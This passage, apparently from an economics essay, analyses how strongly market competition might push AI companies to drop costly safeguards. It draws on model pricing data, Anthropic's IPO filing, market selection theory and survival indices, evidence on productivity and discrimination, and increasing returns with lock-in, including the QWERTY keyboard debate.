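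Price competition is stronger among cheap models. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices follow no clear trend. A safeguard that adds 1% to the price of an economy model offsets about six days of this decline. Companies selling flagship models can probably pass more of the cost on to customers.

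A loss of quality may be more dangerous than a higher price. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in late 2025 were all less than ten months old, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. More than half of the firms in the study used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. If such a firm finds one model slightly better than another, the weaker model may lose nearly all of that firm's business. Quality matters more for some tasks than for others. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play often choose weaker ones.

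A new model sometimes competes mainly with its developer's older models. When Anthropic released new versions of its Sonnet model, most of their users came from earlier Sonnets, and the releases had little effect on demand for other models. Switching costs may be part of the reason. A safeguard would then have to make a new Sonnet worse than the old one before many customers stayed with the old one, and even worse before they left Anthropic.

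### Margins and outside money

Anthropic's application to list its shares, which became public in October 2026, shows what such costs might mean for a leading developer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, about 4% of revenue. On the company's adjusted figures, which leave out some expenses, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion, or 10% of revenue. The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is of little use here because $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

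Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in those six months. A safeguard that added 0.1% to this bill would cost $9 million. One that added 1% would cost $89 million, or about 5% of the adjusted profit, and one that added 10% would cost more than half of that profit. Ordinary business risks are of a similar size. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, so losing one would reduce revenue by about 5% on average.

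Anthropic would not have to close if a safeguard turned its profit into a loss. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to cover operating losses at the first-half rate for about 95 years. But that money is not really spare, because the company's commitments are far larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business because of them, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep funding it.

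For a company in this position, slower growth is a greater threat than a somewhat higher bill. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A safeguard that slowed this work would reduce growth, so the company might give it up sooner than an equally costly one that only raised the computing bill. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This would make sense in the Cournot model, where a firm can bear a much larger cost if few of its rivals are lean.

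### Profits, reserves and survival

None of these models follows firms over time. The theory that does began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, according to the survey *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). Critics had objected that managers don't know enough to maximise anything. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that how a firm became profitable doesn't matter, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear. He noted that survivors need only do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". On this view, a company with a safeguard that costs 1% can survive competition from a rival that wastes 2% on something else.

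Stephen Enke went further in 1951, arguing that only firms that come close to maximising profit survive active competition in the long run. Milton Friedman made the idea famous two years later. Economists now call it the *market selection hypothesis*, a name Blume and Easley introduced.

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later worked out how selection might operate through retained earnings. Firms that make more profit can reinvest more, so they grow faster and eventually own nearly all the capital. In the Cournot example with four firms, suppose a lean firm earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests it all. A competitor whose unit cost is 1% higher earns about 9%, and if the gap lasts, its share of the two firms' combined capital falls from a half to 1% in about 520 years. If its unit cost is 10% higher, this takes about 70 years.

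Winter and Nelson's result assumes that prices stay fixed and that all firms have access to the same technology, so one type of firm is always the fittest. In a real economy, prices change as firms grow. Suppose a lean AI company has lower costs today but needs more chips for each task than a company with a safeguard. As the lean company expands, it may push up the price of chips until its rival is more profitable. Blume and Easley modelled this kind of price change in 2002. In their model, only profit maximisers remain if the economy settles down, but it may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

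Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximises profit eventually goes bankrupt. They took profit maximisation to mean paying owners dividends with the highest expected present value. A firm that does this keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, and at some point a run of losses exceeds the reserve.

For example, a firm might start with a reserve of 5 and each year either gain 1, with a probability of 60%, or lose 1. If it pays out everything above 5, it is certain to go bankrupt eventually, after about 74 years on average. If it never pays a dividend, it has an 87% chance of surviving forever. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports Dutta and Radner's conclusion that, if new firms are varied enough, practically all long-run survivors will be firms that did not maximise profit.

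Average profit is also a poor guide to long-run growth for firms that reinvest everything. In an example based on one of Blume and Easley's, investors bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each dollar bet on the correct side returns two dollars. An investor who always puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails gains 4% per round on average. One who always puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails gains 16% on average, but loses four fifths of their wealth whenever the coin lands tails. In the long run, the first investor's wealth grows by about 2% per round and the second's shrinks by about 25%.

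Blume and Easley show that in any finite group of bold investors, even the lucky few who become very rich eventually lose. Some economists had argued that these few might allow the group to survive, but this works only with infinitely many investors.

A safeguard can lower a company's average profit and still help it survive. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% of capital per round and prevents an accident that has a 1% chance of destroying 80% of capital. The accident costs only 0.8% per round on average, so the safeguard lowers average profit. But a company that reinvests everything would grow about 0.6% faster per round in the long run with the safeguard. This applies only to values that reduce the company's own risk, not to scruples whose benefits go entirely to other people.

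### Investors and the survival index

Firms can also raise money from investors, which could make selection much faster. If all investors knew the true odds and could trade claims on every possible outcome, a firm that failed to maximise profit would never get any capital. But investors who misjudge such a firm may still fund it, and its survival then depends on whether they lose their money.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) showed which investors do so. Their result holds for *complete markets*, where people can bet on or against any event, in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. Each investor has a *survival index*:

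ln *β* − Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*b*).

The discount factor *β* measures patience. In the simplest version of the model, it equals the fraction of wealth the investor saves each round. The second term measures the error in the investor's beliefs. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*b*) over all possible events, where *p* is an event's true probability and *b* is the probability the investor assigns to it. This sum is zero if the beliefs are correct. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses their entire share of consumption, however small the difference.

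This theorem comes close to the claim that any cost is enough, but it applies only after an unlimited number of rounds. In the simplest version, the weaker investor's log odds fall each round, on average, by the difference between the two investors' indices, so this difference plays the part of the selection coefficient *s*. The table shows how fast an investor with a wrong belief loses to an equally patient one who knows that an event has a 50% chance.

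| Believed chance | Belief error | Rounds to fall from 50% to 1% of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |
| 55% | 0.005 | about 910 |
| 60% | 0.02 | about 225 |
| 70% | 0.087 | about 53 |

Small mistakes cost very little, because halving a mistake makes the loss about four times slower.

An investor's patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. The logarithms of 0.99 and 0.98 differ by about 0.01, so having a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98 offsets an additional belief error of about 0.01. An error of 0.01 is equivalent to thinking that an event with a 50% chance has a 57% chance.

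The same trade-off applies to costly values. Suppose an AI agent invests its own capital and gives 1% of it to a good cause each round, so that it saves 98% instead of 99%. It loses to an otherwise identical agent that gives nothing. But it keeps pace with an agent that saves 99% and thinks a 50% event has a 57% chance, and it beats one whose forecasts are less accurate than that. In this model, an agent's values affect its market share only through what it spends on them, and it can make up for that by spending less on something else.

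Selection is much slower when investors learn from experience. Blume and Easley compare investors who all eventually learn the truth, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate. These slower learners still lose everything, but their disadvantage shrinks as they learn. With one extra quantity to estimate, an investor's wealth relative to a faster learner's falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Falling from half of the two investors' combined wealth to 1% then takes about 9,800 times as many rounds as had already passed. If the cost of a safeguard shrinks in the same way as engineers improve it, elimination could take practically forever even though the cost never reaches zero.

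Comparing investors two at a time can be misleading. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, describes a market in which two equally inaccurate investors take turns being richer. A third always copies the beliefs of whichever one is ahead. After each change of leader, the copier keeps following the old leader for a while and loses a little money. These losses add up until the copier has nothing left, even without trading costs. A company that adopts or drops a safeguard whenever the leading company does could similarly lose to companies that stick to either policy.

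### Where the survival index fails

When people can't bet on every outcome, an investor with wrong beliefs can drive out one who is right. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles in value every round. One investor knows this, and the other thinks it triples. The optimist saves more than the realist because he expects a higher return. They start with equal wealth, and after ten rounds the realist has less than 2% of the total.

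The realist loses because there is no way to bet against the optimist's forecast. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example. In a more complicated version, a second asset that allows such bets reverses the result. Something similar may happen in AI funding. While a company is private, someone who thinks it is cutting too many corners has few ways to bet on its failure, so its capital comes from people who think it will succeed.

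Economic growth can also change the ranking, because Blume and Easley show that it adds a term to the index that depends on risk aversion. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, especially if they are more risk-averse. If the economy grows by 2% a year and two investors have coefficients of relative risk aversion of 2 and 2.5, the less risk-averse investor's index rises by about 0.01 a year relative to the other's, enough to offset a belief error of that size.

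*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) gives a general analysis of the simpler case in which investors have identical preferences. In complete markets, the more accurate investor eventually dominates if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits. If neither does, a less accurate investor may survive.

### How slow selection is among investors

Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If their preferences are identical, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose everything, but in calibrations of the model this is "excessively slow". If their preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong may come to dominate the market.

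A rough calculation shows why selection can be so slow. Suppose two investors have logarithmic preferences, and one is wrong about the growth rate of an asset whose value has a volatility of 18% a year. The belief error per year is half the square of the ratio of the mistake to the volatility. An investor who is wrong by one percentage point takes about 3,000 years to fall from half of the two investors' combined wealth to 1%. A two-point mistake takes about 740 years, and a five-point mistake about 120. With a one-point mistake, luck has a larger effect than the mistake for about the first 1,300 years.

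An investor who has lost nearly all their wealth can still affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) gives a numerical example in which a pessimist and a realist trade a stock that pays out only after 400 periods. By period 100 the realist almost certainly owns nearly all the wealth, yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock is about five times as volatile as it would be with only one type of investor. The pessimist has bet on very bad outcomes, in which even a small payment is worth a great deal, and those outcomes strongly affect the stock's price.

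## What industry data show about the strength of selection

Plants that make the same product differ greatly in efficiency. If competition quickly removed every avoidable cost, they would all be about equally efficient. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports the spread of *total factor productivity*, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. In an average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five to one in China and India.

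A 1% cost is tiny compared with this spread. If productivity in an American industry follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a cost of 0.1% moves a typical plant from the 50th percentile to the 49.8th, a cost of 1% moves it to the 48th, and a cost of 10% moves it to the 34th. Even with the 10% cost, the plant would be more efficient than about a third of the plants in business.

Some of those plants are about to close, and others have just had a bad year. Syverson reports that plants typically keep between 60% and 80% of their productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At that rate, at least two thirds of a gap disappears within five years, whereas a company that keeps a safeguard may pay for it every year. Syverson also reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied,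 which makes the direction of selection fairly clear but leaves its strength uncertain.

### Productivity and growth

Most theories of competition predict that efficient firms will grow faster, because they can charge less or have more profit to reinvest. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested this on Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using records from about 1990 to 2004. They measured productivity as value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) per employee. They report that differences in productivity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in sales growth within most industries, although the formula they give implies an average of about 12%. By the same formula, productivity accounted for about 35% of the variation in profit margins, but higher margins had little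 connection with growth.

Inefficiency in these industries mostly reduced firms' profits, and inefficient firms grew about as fast as their rivals. Winter and Nelson's account of selection depends on a strong link from profit to growth, which is weak here. An owner who accepts a 9% return where others earn 10% might therefore keep a costly safeguard for a long time.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. It divides each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms improving and the part that came from employment moving to more productive firms. It also estimates how much of the variation in sales growth is associated with productivity. The table gives the result for the median industry.

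| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to employment moving between firms | Variation in sales growth that went with productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Selection was no stronger in Britain and America than in France and Germany, although people usually think the first two have freer markets. Averaging over three or four years doesn't change the results much; productivity then explains between 10% and 15% of the variation in growth.

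A cost that explains little of the variation in firms' growth can still be harmful in the long run. If half of all French firms had a safeguard that lowered their annual growth rate by one percentage point, the safeguard would explain only about 0.06% of the variation in growth, because growth rates vary so much for other reasons. Yet over 460 years, those firms' share of the total would fall from half to 1%.

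Nearly all of the link between productivity and growth comes from *changes* in productivity. In the median industry, a 1% rise in productivity goes with about 0.2 percentage points of extra sales growth in the same year. Productivity that was 1% higher in the previous year goes with about the same amount less growth, so the two cancel out for a firm whose productivity stays the same. If these figures reflect cause and effect, a firm that adopts a safeguard with a 1% cost loses about 0.2% of its sales in the first year. It then grows as fast as its rivals, so the gap stays at about 0.2%.

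Even this effect may partly reflect sales growth raising measured productivity. When a firm receives a large, unexpected order, the same staff produce and sell more, so sales and value added per employee rise together. Dosi and colleagues expect such problems to make productivity look more important than it is.

Their data also suggest how much luck affects firms' growth. In the earlier example of two firms, a 1% growth cost took 400 years to matter as much as luck, assuming that luck changed the ratio of their sizes by about 20% a year. Within an industry, yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of about 20% in France and 40% in the United Kingdom, and the regressions leave about 60% of this variation unexplained. If the unexplained part is luck, and is independent from firm to firm and year to year, the same cost would take about 470 years to matter as much as luck in France and 1,900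 years in the United Kingdom.

Dosi and colleagues suggest that lasting differences in productivity matter so little because official industries lump together firms that don't compete. A Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari all belong to the car industry, but hardly anybody chooses between them. Fiat can be less productive than Ferrari for decades without losing customers to it, while any improvement at Fiat may win customers from other makers of small cars. If so, selection could be strong among close substitutes and still look weak across the industry.

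One study of a narrower market supports this. Uwe Cantner and colleagues (2012) scored individual models of compact car in Germany on price and four main features, and found that better models gained market share, as theory predicts. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, cite this result to help explain their findings about new American firms, which resemble those for established manufacturers. Productivity accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the new firms' growth, almost entirely through changes in productivity, and profitability accounted for about 1.4%. The figure for productivity was 11% in high-tech industries and 20% in the rest. Dosi and colleagues suggest that young high-tech firms may compete more through new products than through efficiency, and that outside finance may keep them going until those products are ready.

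### Which businesses close

Efficiency could also affect which businesses close. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri followed a representative sample of independent American businesses from their start in 2004 until 2011. About 7.3% of the least productive fifth in any year closed the following year, compared with 4.6% of the most productive fifth. About 29% of the firms that closed came from the top two fifths for productivity. Closures depended on the *level* of productivity, but it explained only about 6% of the variation in them, while the founders' characteristics, such as age and experience, explained about 11%.

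The two closure rates correspond to a selection coefficient of about 2.8% a year. If every firm stayed in its productivity group and nothing else changed, the bottom group would take about 160 years to shrink from 50% to 1% of the firms in the two groups, which is slow for such a large difference in efficiency.

*Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry* (Collard-Wexler, 2011) reports that about 7% of American concrete plants in the bottom fifth for productivity closed each year, compared with 3% in the top fifth. Part of the paper's explanation for this slow selection is that building a plant is expensive and the owner can't get all the money back. Owners therefore keep existing plants open even when they are too inefficient to have been worth building.

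Productivity also fluctuates, so the owner of a plant that does badly this year has reason to keep it open in case next year is better. Collard-Wexler built a model of owners' decisions to open, close and invest, fitted it to the data, and changed one condition at a time. In the model, closures would be seven times as responsive to productivity if each plant's productivity never changed. Lowering the unrecoverable cost of entry by 20% led to more openings and closures but did not make closures more responsive to productivity.

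The first of these experiments is the relevant one for a safeguard with a permanent cost. Collard-Wexler estimates that a plant in the top fifth for efficiency makes about 1.5 times as much from the same inputs as one in the bottom fifth. If closure rates respond in proportion to efficiency, and a lasting cost has seven times the effect of an ordinary efficiency gap, plants with a 10% cost would take about 60 years to fall from half of the total to 1% through closures alone. Plants with a 1% cost would take about 630 years, or about 4,400 if a lasting cost had only the ordinary effect. These are rough extrapolations from one industry, but they show that an owner will tolerate a much larger cost if they think it is temporary.

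### How measurement error affects the results

Suppose a concrete plant reports too little output because of a clerical mistake. The mistake doesn't make the plant any likelier to close, but in the data it becomes an inefficient plant that survived. Many such errors make closure look less dependent on efficiency than it is. If the errors are random, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by

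*V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of true productivity and *E* is the variance of the errors.

In Collard-Wexler's simplest estimate, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity is four times as productive as one at the 10th, but the ratio falls to two to one after he separates true productivity from measurement error. On a logarithmic scale, the true spread is half the measured spread, so its variance is a quarter as large. A simple comparison using measured productivity would then understate the effect of productivity by a factor of about four.

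Prices cause a different problem, because most records give a plant's revenue and not the quantity it produced. An efficient plant often charges less, so its revenue understates its efficiency. An inefficient one may have high revenue because its customers have no other supplier. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They concluded that earlier work had failed to separate the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and had understated both. For the same reason, it would be hard to assess from revenue a safeguard that raises a company's costs but attracts customers.

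Measurement error can also make selection look stronger than it is. Bottazzi and Dosi's teams calculated both growth and productivity partly from sales. If a firm reports too much revenue one year, its measured growth and productivity both rise, so the two can appear linked even when they aren't. This may help explain why growth seems to depend so little on lasting productivity gaps and so much on yearly changes.

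Comparing places with more and less competition avoids some of these problems. Concrete is expensive to transport, so builders can choose among many plants only where plants are close together. Syverson found that in such places the least productive plants were more productive than those elsewhere, average productivity was higher, and productivity varied less from plant to plant. This would happen if competition removed the worst plants, but also if managers with more rivals nearby worked harder to improve.

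*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), by Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen, found a similar pattern in management, based on interviews with managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Well-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Very badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak and where a family had passed control of the company to the eldest son. These families were still acting on a costly preference for choosing the chief executive by birth.

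### Employers who pay for a prejudice

Employer discrimination is a closer parallel to a costly value than low productivity is, because the employer gives up profit for the sake of a preference, while owners usually want to correct low productivity. Gary Becker analysed discrimination this way in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his model, an employer prejudiced against women treats a wage of *w* as though it were *w* × (1 + *d*), where *d* measures the strength of the prejudice. If women earn 90 cents for work that earns men a dollar, an employer whose *d* is above about 11% hires only men.

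If wages make up half of this prejudiced employer's costs and half of a rival's staff are women, the prejudiced employer's total costs are about 2.6% higher than the rival's. Becker's theory predicts that less prejudiced employers will expand at the expense of more prejudiced ones. Kenneth Arrow later objected that, under strong competition, the theory predicts the disappearance of the discrimination it was meant to explain.

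Prejudice can survive in the model in two ways. An owner can pay for it out of profits, provided that the firm still covers its other costs. The cost may also disappear while some employers are still prejudiced, because unprejudiced firms hire more women as they expand and so bid up women's wages. Once men and women earn the same, an employer who hires only men no longer pays extra for doing so, and selection stops.

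Using data on American plants and firms, Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske found in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002) that among plants with a lot of market power, those that employed more women were more profitable. This suggests that the others were giving up profit by discriminating. Among plants with little market power, there was no such difference. The researchers found little evidence that employers who seemed to discriminate grew more slowly over five years or were bought out by employers who didn't.

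Five years is a short time for such a test. Even if the 2.6% cost in the example slowed growth by 2.6% a year, prejudiced employers who started with half the market would still have about 47% of it after five years. The result does show that employers with market power could keep paying for the preference for that long.

Competition had a clearer effect on American banks. For much of the twentieth century, state laws restricted where banks could open branches, which protected many of them from rivals. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan studied the removal of these restrictions in *The Division of Spoils* (2001). Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% afterwards, but women's fell by only about 3%, and women's share of management jobs rose. Protected banks had apparently shared their extra profits mainly with men. Managers could alter pay and promotion in the banks they already ran, so most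 of the change did not require any bank to close.

Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner's *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014) follows Austrian start-ups and treats a share of women far below the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, and those that survived hired more women over time. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted about as long as typical ones. Weber and Zulehner infer prejudice from hiring and don't measure its cost directly, so some of the firms with few women may have closed for other reasons.

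Devah Pager and her colleagues observed discrimination more directly. In 2004 they had applicants with matched qualifications but different racial backgrounds apply for the same entry-level jobs in New York. In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016), Pager reported that about 36% of the employers that had discriminated were out of business by 2010, compared with 17% of the others.

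That difference amounts to a selection coefficient of about 4% a year, larger than the coefficient between the most and least productive new firms. At that rate, discriminating employers would fall from half of all employers to 1% in a little over a century. But the sample was small, the period included a severe recession, and a single application is an unreliable measure of whether an employer usually discriminates. Managers who choose staff badly may also make other bad decisions. If so, much of the 4% would be due to poor management in general, and a well-run firm with the same prejudice might last much longer.

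### From employers to AI companies

If discrimination adds 2.6% to a company's costs, a rival that doesn't discriminate has the same cost advantage as it would from skipping a safety test that adds 2.6%. This is true even though discrimination harms people and the test is supposed to protect them. Evidence that competition reduces discrimination is therefore also evidence that it could reduce safeguards that customers don't pay more for and no law requires.

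Law is an important difference between the cases. Discrimination by sex or race in hiring had been illegal in the United States since 1964, so employers in the American studies who discriminated risked lawsuits as well as lower profits. That risk may explain some of what looks like competitive selection. For AI companies, a law could have the opposite effect by making it expensive to *drop* a safeguard.

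Ownership also matters, because a family that owns a factory can accept lower profits, as many of the inefficient firms in these studies seem to have done. An AI company that needs new investment every year has less freedom to do this, unless its investors share its values or don't notice the cost. The banks and the surviving Austrian start-ups suggest that a company under pressure will often change its behaviour long before it fails. A safeguard could therefore disappear from the AI industry within a few years even if every company survived.

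The rates in these studies are also yearly rates for organisations with buildings and staff. They are a reasonable guide to competition between AI developers, which hire, borrow and invest much as other companies do, but a poor guide to competition between AI agents, which could be copied thousands of times overnight and shut down the next day, much faster than any of these firms could open or close branches.

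## Increasing returns and the protection of incumbents

Most of the calculations so far assume that a type's percentage growth does not depend on how common the type is. This could be wrong in the soup market. If ninety of the hundred stalls use the expensive stock, its supplier can deliver in bulk and charge less, while the ten stalls with the other stock pay for small deliveries. The recipe that would otherwise be cheaper may then cost more. Economists call it *increasing returns* when a type grows faster the more common or larger it already is. Under increasing returns, a less efficient type can keep a better one from replacing it because it is bigger.

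### A growth law with an exponent

The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described the growth of self-copying molecules with the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*^*p*,

where *x* is the size of a type, *k* its efficiency and *p* the effect of size. Each unit of the type therefore grows at the rate *k* × *x*^(*p* − 1). Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, summarise what follows. If *p* is 1, size has no effect on percentage growth and the type with the highest *k* wins, however small its advantage. If *p* is below 1, all the types survive. If *p* is above 1, the common type tends to win.

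Most of the artificial replicators that chemists have studied grow with *p* near ½. A new copy sticks to the molecule that served as its template, and neither can be copied again until they separate. Molecules of a common type bind to each other more often, which slows that type's growth more than a rare type's. In the long run, each type's share is proportional to *k*^(1/(1 − *p*)), or *k*² when *p* is ½. If there are only two types and one has a *k* 1% lower than the other's, it keeps 49.5% of the total. If its *k* is 10% lower, it keeps about 45%.

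Coexistence depends on each type mainly limiting its own growth. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) shows that if different types stick to each other as readily as to their own kind, the more efficient one takes over again. In business, running out of customers who like its particular product slows only the firm itself, whereas a chip shortage slows its rivals too.

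With *p* above 1, a lead in size can make up for a lower *k*. Suppose *p* is 1.1 and an incumbent is ten times the size of its rival. With equal *k*, the incumbent's percentage growth would be 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times the rival's. A rival whose *k* is 20% higher therefore still falls further behind, while one whose *k* is 30% higher catches up. A newcomer a thousandth of the incumbent's size would need a *k* about twice as high as the incumbent's. The table shows how much larger a costly type must be to keep a lean one from catching up.

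| Reduction in *k* | *p* = 1.01 | *p* = 1.1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times as large | 1.01 times | 1.002 times |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 1.11 times | 1.02 times |
| 10% | about 38,000 times | 2.9 times | 1.23 times |

(These are reductions in the growth rate itself, so a 1% reduction turns growth of 5% a round into 4.95%.)

Even mildly increasing returns can keep selection from eliminating a small cost, but they also protect a lean incumbent against a newcomer with a safeguard. If *p* is 1.1 and the lean type has a tenfold lead, the newcomer must make up the cost of the safeguard and also be more than 26% better at something else. No population can follow the law for long when *p* is above 1, because it would reach infinite size in a finite time. The law may still describe the period in which one type gets ahead.

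### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The growth law does not explain how a type gets its lead. The economist W. Brian Arthur addressed this in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or technology B and keeps it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. A buyer's benefit from a technology is their own liking for it plus an amount that rises with the number of people who already have it. At first everybody follows their own taste, so the lead moves back and forth at random. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that even buyers who prefer the other one choose it. From then on its lead can only grow, which Arthur calls *lock-in*.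 An observer who knows everybody's tastes, but not the order of arrival, can predict that one technology will take the market but not which one.

Suppose that buyers abandon their favourite once the other technology is ten adopters ahead. Lock-in then takes an average of a hundred purchases, and a technology with a lead of five has a 75% chance of winning. Now suppose that A has a safeguard that puts some people off, so that only 99 buyers prefer A for every 100 who prefer B. By the formula that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives for unequal numbers of buyers, A's chance of winning from an equal start is

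1 / (1 + (1/(1 − *s*))^*L*),

where *s* is the proportional loss of supporters (here 1%) and *L* is the lead that causes lock-in (here ten). The chance is 47.5%. If lock-in required a lead of a hundred, it would be 27%.

These figures match the ones for drift in populations of ten and a hundred, because for small costs the formula is almost the same as Kimura's, with *L* in place of *N*. The stronger the increasing returns, the smaller the lead that settles the contest, and the less time selection has to act on a small cost. A 10% loss of supporters leaves A with a 26% chance of winning if *L* is ten, but only about one in 38,000 if *L* is a hundred.

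Arthur's result does not apply to every technology that improves with use, because the two technologies may share the market permanently if the benefits of wider adoption level off. He also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, so no company can cut its price to win the early buyers. The buyers in his model look only at past adoptions. He thinks lock-in would usually become more likely if they also tried to guess which technology would win, since they would choose the one they expected to win.

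### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes developed by 1873 for a typewriter whose metal typebars tended to jam. August Dvorak patented an apparently faster layout in 1936, but QWERTY stayed in place. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this was because typists, employers and typing schools all had to use the same layout, and trained typists found it hard to learn a new one.

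Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They reviewed the experiments again in *Typing Errors* (1996), in the magazine *Reason*. In a wartime US Navy study, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75% faster, compared with 28% for a group that practised on QWERTY. But the study calculated the two gains differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak had run the experiment. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that practised on QWERTY.

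Neil Kay accepted part of each side's case. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) pointed out that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak's layout 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. He argued that an advantage of that size would normally win if there were no barriers to switching. But he rejected the idea that QWERTY had succeeded by accident. Jamming was most likely when a typist struck two letters with neighbouring typebars in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he counted such pairs in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington, they would have come up about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY solved the jamming problem very well, and it remained in use after the problem had gone.

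Whether or not the market made a mistake, QWERTY could easily have survived a disadvantage of a few per cent. In 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak's layout after 104 hours of training, though the true advantage may be smaller because no comparison group practised on QWERTY. At 2.6%, an employer who paid for the training would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to get those hours back, and many typists would have left by then. Arthur's working paper mentions a report that Dvorak's layout was 35% faster. If that were right, an employer would have recovered the training time in about 300 hours, and it is hard to believe that nearly all employers would have passed that up. The keyboard is therefore decent evidence that switching costs can protect a small disadvantage for a century, but poor evidence that they can protect a large one.

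### Feedback loops in the AI industry

AI developers benefit from several feedback loops. Revenue pays for computing capacity, which helps a company build better models and earn more revenue. Users generate data that developers can learn from. A company whose software is already on people's phones and office computers can add its model there cheaply. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so the developer with the best model may improve its models faster than its competitors do.

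All of this helps large developers, but *p* is above 1 only if they grow faster than small ones in percentage terms. A company with ten times its rival's revenue can buy ten times the computing capacity, but if that makes its models only slightly better, it may grow no faster than the rival.

Customers who have built a product around one model face switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists connections to other software, access credentials, prompt collections and in-house tests tuned to a model's behaviour. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds the memory a provider stores for its users, which may make leaving harder even while prices fall. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes routing software that makes switching easier by letting a company send its requests to whichever model it prefers, although this helps less if a product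 relies on one model's special features.

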